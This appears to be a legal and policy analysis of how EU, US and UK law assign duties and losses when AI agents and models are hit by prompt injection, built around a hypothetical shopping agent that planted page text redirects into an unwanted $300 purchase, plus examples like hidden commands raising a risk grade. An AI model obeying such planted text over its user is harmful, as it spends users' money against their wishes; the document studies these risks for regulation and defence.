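The AI Act's main duties apply to providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

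Article 14 does not require reviewers to catch a minimum share of errors. A bank might therefore comply if its trained officers can overrule the model, even if those officers read little beyond the model's summaries. However, reviewers in experiments often followed wrong advice.

The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. It lists poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err, but does not mention prompt injection. A hidden command that improves a risk grade alters an output, so the duty seems to cover verdict attacks as well as action attacks.

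False statements are harder to classify. Suppose a homeowner falsely writes that the insurer's assessor has already approved a claim. A court might decide that the homeowner exploited a vulnerability in the model, or simply lied to an insurer that failed to check. The meaning of "unauthorised" could also matter, because the homeowner is entitled to submit documents but not to approve the claim.

The article requires protection "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" but does not specify how much resistance is enough. Providers must declare their system's accuracy, but nothing expressly requires them to publish an attack success rate. Technical standards should eventually make the required level of protection more precise, but they are late, which is one reason the EU postponed the duties.

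### Which uses count as high-risk

Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that handles payment disputes for merchants, summarises the Act's finance entries. The table adds the other uses most relevant to prompt injection.

| Use | High-risk? | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a person's credit | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Detecting financial fraud | No, an exception to the credit entry | |
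| Assessing risk and setting prices for life or health insurance | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Deciding a home-insurance claim | Not listed | |
| Triage of emergency patients | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Diagnostic software that needs outside assessment as a medical device | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety components of critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Sorting a company's security alerts | Usually not | |
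| Shopping for a consumer | Not listed | |

The list mostly reflects how badly a system could harm the people it judges, which is a poor guide to what attackers will target. A model that decides whether a transfer looks fraudulent is an obvious target, but the exception means Article 15 doesn't apply to it. (EU banks still have general duties to secure their computer systems under a separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act.) The credit entry covers only natural persons, so it excludes a loan to an incorporated bakery. Most security tools also fall outside the list, because the Act's recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity from the infrastructure category.

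A provider can also argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it performs only a preparatory task, such as organising a file before a person assesses it. Exempting software that summarises applications on this ground would be generous, since a manipulated summary can change the decision. The exemption does not apply when the system profiles people, as a credit assessment normally does. A provider that claims it must document its reasoning.

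The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days earlier, moved them to the dates in the table. Systems already on the market by the new dates generally do not have to meet the duties until their design changes significantly. Replacing the underlying language model might well count as such a change, which would give some operators a reason to keep an older model that is less resistant to prompt injection.

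A system that meets the requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. For medical devices and some other products, the Commission has until August 2027 to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because product law already gives equivalent protection. The duties it may limit include those in Articles 14 and 15.

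### American rules for medicine and banking

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device, but a 2016 law excludes some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a guideline;
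- it gives its recommendations to a health professional;
- it lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software.

This line determines who must meet the device cybersecurity rules. Since 2023, a company seeking approval for a device that contains software and can connect to the internet has had to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities and a list of the software's components. The company must also show that its processes give reasonable assurance that the device is secure. The statute does not mention prompt injection, but its wording is broad enough to include it.

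Software that reads scans cannot use the exclusion, so a company whose product might follow instructions hidden in a scan has to address security before selling it. A tool that summarises discharge letters for doctors may qualify for the exclusion, even though a planted sentence could distort its output in much the same way. The fourth condition is based on the assumption that doctors are protected if they can check the basis for a recommendation, but physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment often gave up correct answers after reading the cited passages. A chatbot that advises patients fails the third condition, although the FDA can still choose not to enforce its rules, as it signalled in Utah.

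American financial regulators have said more about AI agents than about prompt injection. According to Chargeflow, Federal Reserve Governor Christopher Waller said in September 2026 that trust was the biggest barrier to shopping through AI agents and named sign-in checks, liability and fraud as open problems. The same month, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said it was not the time for new laws on agents but warned companies against using agents to avoid blame. Neither official set a rule, and there seems to be no US financial regulation specifically for prompt injection, so banks have to apply their general duties on security and fraud.

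### Was the payment authorised?

Suppose a customer gives an agent a valid payment credential and asks it to buy running shoes. Text planted on a shop's page causes the agent to use the credential to buy a $300 club membership instead. The customer never wanted the membership and does not use it.

#### Debit cards and bank transfers in the United States

Regulation E covers debit cards and most other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. Under the regulation (eCFR), a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access. Under the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB (2016), if a consumer lets a relative or colleague make transfers and that person goes beyond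 what she allowed, she bears the whole loss until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.

When an agent makes a payment, who bears the loss depends on who "initiated" it. One plausible reading is that the agent is just a tool, so the customer initiated the payment and bears the loss. Another is that the agent's provider initiated it, in which case the commentary on family members probably applies and the customer still bears the loss. The regulation, in the text reproduced by Lexaris, defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so the provider can be the person but the software cannot.

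On the third reading, whoever planted the text initiated the payment by taking control of the agent, and the customer did not authorise it. The Oklahoma Bankers Association's *Reg E FAQs* explains that the CFPB already treats a transfer as unauthorised when a fraudster obtained the means of access by deception. The comparison is imperfect because whoever planted the text never obtains the credential and only influences the software that holds it.

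Lawyers disagree about how clearly existing law settles who bears the loss. The law firm Goodwin, in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), considers it "largely settled" that a user who hands over credentials is responsible to the bank for what follows. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that agents could dramatically increase banks' liability. The Consumer Bankers Association says it is uncertain how existing rules apply. The official commentary supports Goodwin's view, which is probably the best prediction for a customer who gives an agent her password. But the commentary describes a trusted person who exceeds their authority, whereas a hijacked agent follows a stranger's instructions. Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026.

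How much the customer loses depends on how the payment is classified. If it was authorised, she loses $300 unless somebody else compensates her. If it was unauthorised and involved a lost or stolen card, she would owe at most $50 if she reported the loss within two business days of learning of it, and up to $500 if she took longer (Benton, 2025, *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*). An injection involves no lost card, so she might owe nothing if she reported the payment within 60 days of the bank sending the statement. The bank could not charge her more for carelessness, such as choosing an unsafe agent.

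#### Credit cards and business payments

For credit cards, Regulation Z also treats a payment as authorised if the person who made it had "apparent" authority, which roughly means that the customer's conduct made it reasonable to believe that person could act for her. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. But the customer can also dispute goods or services that she did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. If she wins the dispute, the merchant usually bears the loss.

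That result is fair if the merchant planted the text, but less fair if a stranger planted it in a review, because an honest merchant would then pay for someone else's attack. Merchants also worry that customers who merely regret a purchase will blame the agent.

Businesses have less protection. Under the state laws that govern commercial payment orders, a bank and its customer can agree on a reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally liable for the payment even if nobody authorised it. A company whose invoice agent pays a fraudster would therefore usually have to recover the money from the fraudster or the agent's provider.

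#### What card-network rules change

Chargeflow reports that Visa's October 2026 rules make the cardholder responsible for an agent provider's actions. That helps a merchant or bank contest a claim. But Benton notes that a bank cannot use an agreement to impose more liability on a customer than Regulation E allows. Visa's rule therefore should not make a customer pay for a debit payment that the law treats as unauthorised.

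An injection may be hard to prove under any of these rules. Visa requires agent providers to keep order confirmations available for 120 days, but TinyFish, which publishes a newsletter on AI agents, points out that such records do not show why the agent chose as it did. The customer would need a copy of what the agent read, including text she could not see. By the time she complains, the shop may have changed the page, and the agent's provider may hold the only copy.

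### The British position

In Britain, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the payment provider. If the case of the $300 membership arose there, the customer's bank could argue that she agreed to let the agent pay, while she could argue that she agreed only to buy shoes. If she did not consent to the payment, her bank would normally have to refund it unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

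Since October 2024, banks have also had to reimburse most consumers whom fraudsters trick into making bank transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. The scheme covers payments that the consumer authorised, but it excludes card payments and requires the fraudster to have deceived the consumer. It is unclear whether deceiving the consumer's software is enough.

If she paid by credit card, she may do better by claiming from the card issuer, which shares the shop's liability for misrepresentation on most purchases priced above £100 and up to £30,000. She would still have to show that text aimed at her agent misrepresented something to her, and the shop would have to be responsible for it.

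In July 2026 the UK government acknowledged that the payment regulations predate the development of AI and asked whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. The consultation closed on 6 October, and Chargeflow found no response by mid-November. The UK government's *Payments Forward Plan* schedules the financial regulator's consultations and policy statements on the wider rules for 2027 and 2028, so this central question may not be settled for some time.

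### Who bears the loss first

| Payment for the unwanted membership | Who probably pays first | Who might have to pay instead |
|---|---|---|
| US debit card, authorised | Customer | The agent's provider, if it broke its contract |
| US debit card, unauthorised | Bank | The merchant, under card-network rules |
| US credit card, successful dispute over the service | Merchant | The agent's provider, if the merchant's contract allows |
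| US business payment, agreed security procedure followed | Business | The agent's provider or the fraudster |
| UK payment within the customer's consent | Customer | The card issuer or the shop, if the shop misrepresented something |
| UK payment outside the customer's consent | Bank or card issuer | The customer, if grossly negligent |

The agent's provider does not pay first in any of the table's cases. Goodwin regards disputes between users and these providers as the main unresolved risk, because payment statutes do not cover them. Courts would have to examine what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted the request and what records exist. Large merchants can use contracts to pass losses to the provider, but small merchants and consumers seldom have the bargaining power to do so.

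Asking users to approve each payment makes it easier to decide whether they authorised it, but the result may not be fairer. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, requires biometric approval such as Face ID. A customer who approves a $300 membership this way has plainly authorised it, even if she misread the request. If planted text only changed which shoes the agent recommended, she would still have genuinely approved the purchase and would have little basis for a claim.

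### Where the loss should fall

One common principle is to put a loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, which gives them a reason to do so. For a hijacked shopping agent, this favours putting the loss on the deployer, the company that offers the agent to customers. The deployer chooses the model, decides what the agent may buy without asking and can record what the agent reads.

Suppose injections cause 500 unwanted $300 payments a year through one agent service, totaling $150,000. A security check costing $50,000 would prevent 80% of these losses, or $120,000. If customers bear the losses, the deployer saves $50,000 by leaving out the check, unless enough customers leave to cancel the saving. If the deployer bears the losses, adding the check saves it $70,000.

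The argument for making the model's maker bear the loss is that only the maker can train the model to resist injection, and one improvement protects every deployer. Models differ widely in how well they resist, which suggests that liability could push makers to improve. But the maker of a general-purpose model does not control what a shop's agent may spend, and no training lets a model check a false claim against records it cannot see. If the model's weights are freely downloadable, there may also be no contract with the maker under which to claim. The distinction between maker and deployer matters less when one company both makes the model and runs the agent, as OpenAI does.

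One can reasonably argue that users should bear some of the loss, since they choose an agent and decide how much freedom to give it. Full refunds might also make them careless or encourage false claims. But users cannot inspect hidden text or test a model. A small fixed share, like the $50 in Regulation E, would give them some reason to take care without making them pay the full loss from an attack they could not have seen.

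Banks are good at spreading losses and can block suspicious payments, but a payment from a hijacked agent may not look suspicious if the agent presents valid credentials. Digital Transactions, a payments trade publication, describes such a case and concludes that no established framework divides the loss among the customer, the agent's provider and the bank. Making banks refund customers first would at least get people their money back quickly. Banks would then need a right to recover the money from a deployer whose agent failed, so that deployers have an incentive to prevent such failures.

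The European Commission has proposed a different approach in its Digital Fairness Act of November 2026. According to Chargeflow, consumers could choose whether an agent must confirm every purchase, some purchases or none, and would keep their consumer rights in each case. The agent would also have to disclose any payment its provider receives for proposing a contract. The proposal is not yet law, does not cover financial services and leaves the validity of contracts to national law. The disclosure rule would not reveal a prompt injection, because the provider would not know that planted text had influenced the agent.

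#### When the victim is not a customer

If an injection corrupts an institution's own decision, the institution's incentive to prevent it depends on who bears the loss. A bank that lends £80,000 to a weak business loses its own money, so it has a reason to pay for better checks even without a legal duty. If the bank wrongly clears a money-laundering transfer, the victims of the original crime bear the loss, and the bank may lose nothing unless a regulator penalises it.

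The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A patient injured by a software defect can claim against the manufacturer, whose liability is not reduced because an attacker also contributed to the injury. The patient still has to prove the defect, although courts can order disclosure of evidence and sometimes presume a defect. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help the customer with the unwanted membership.
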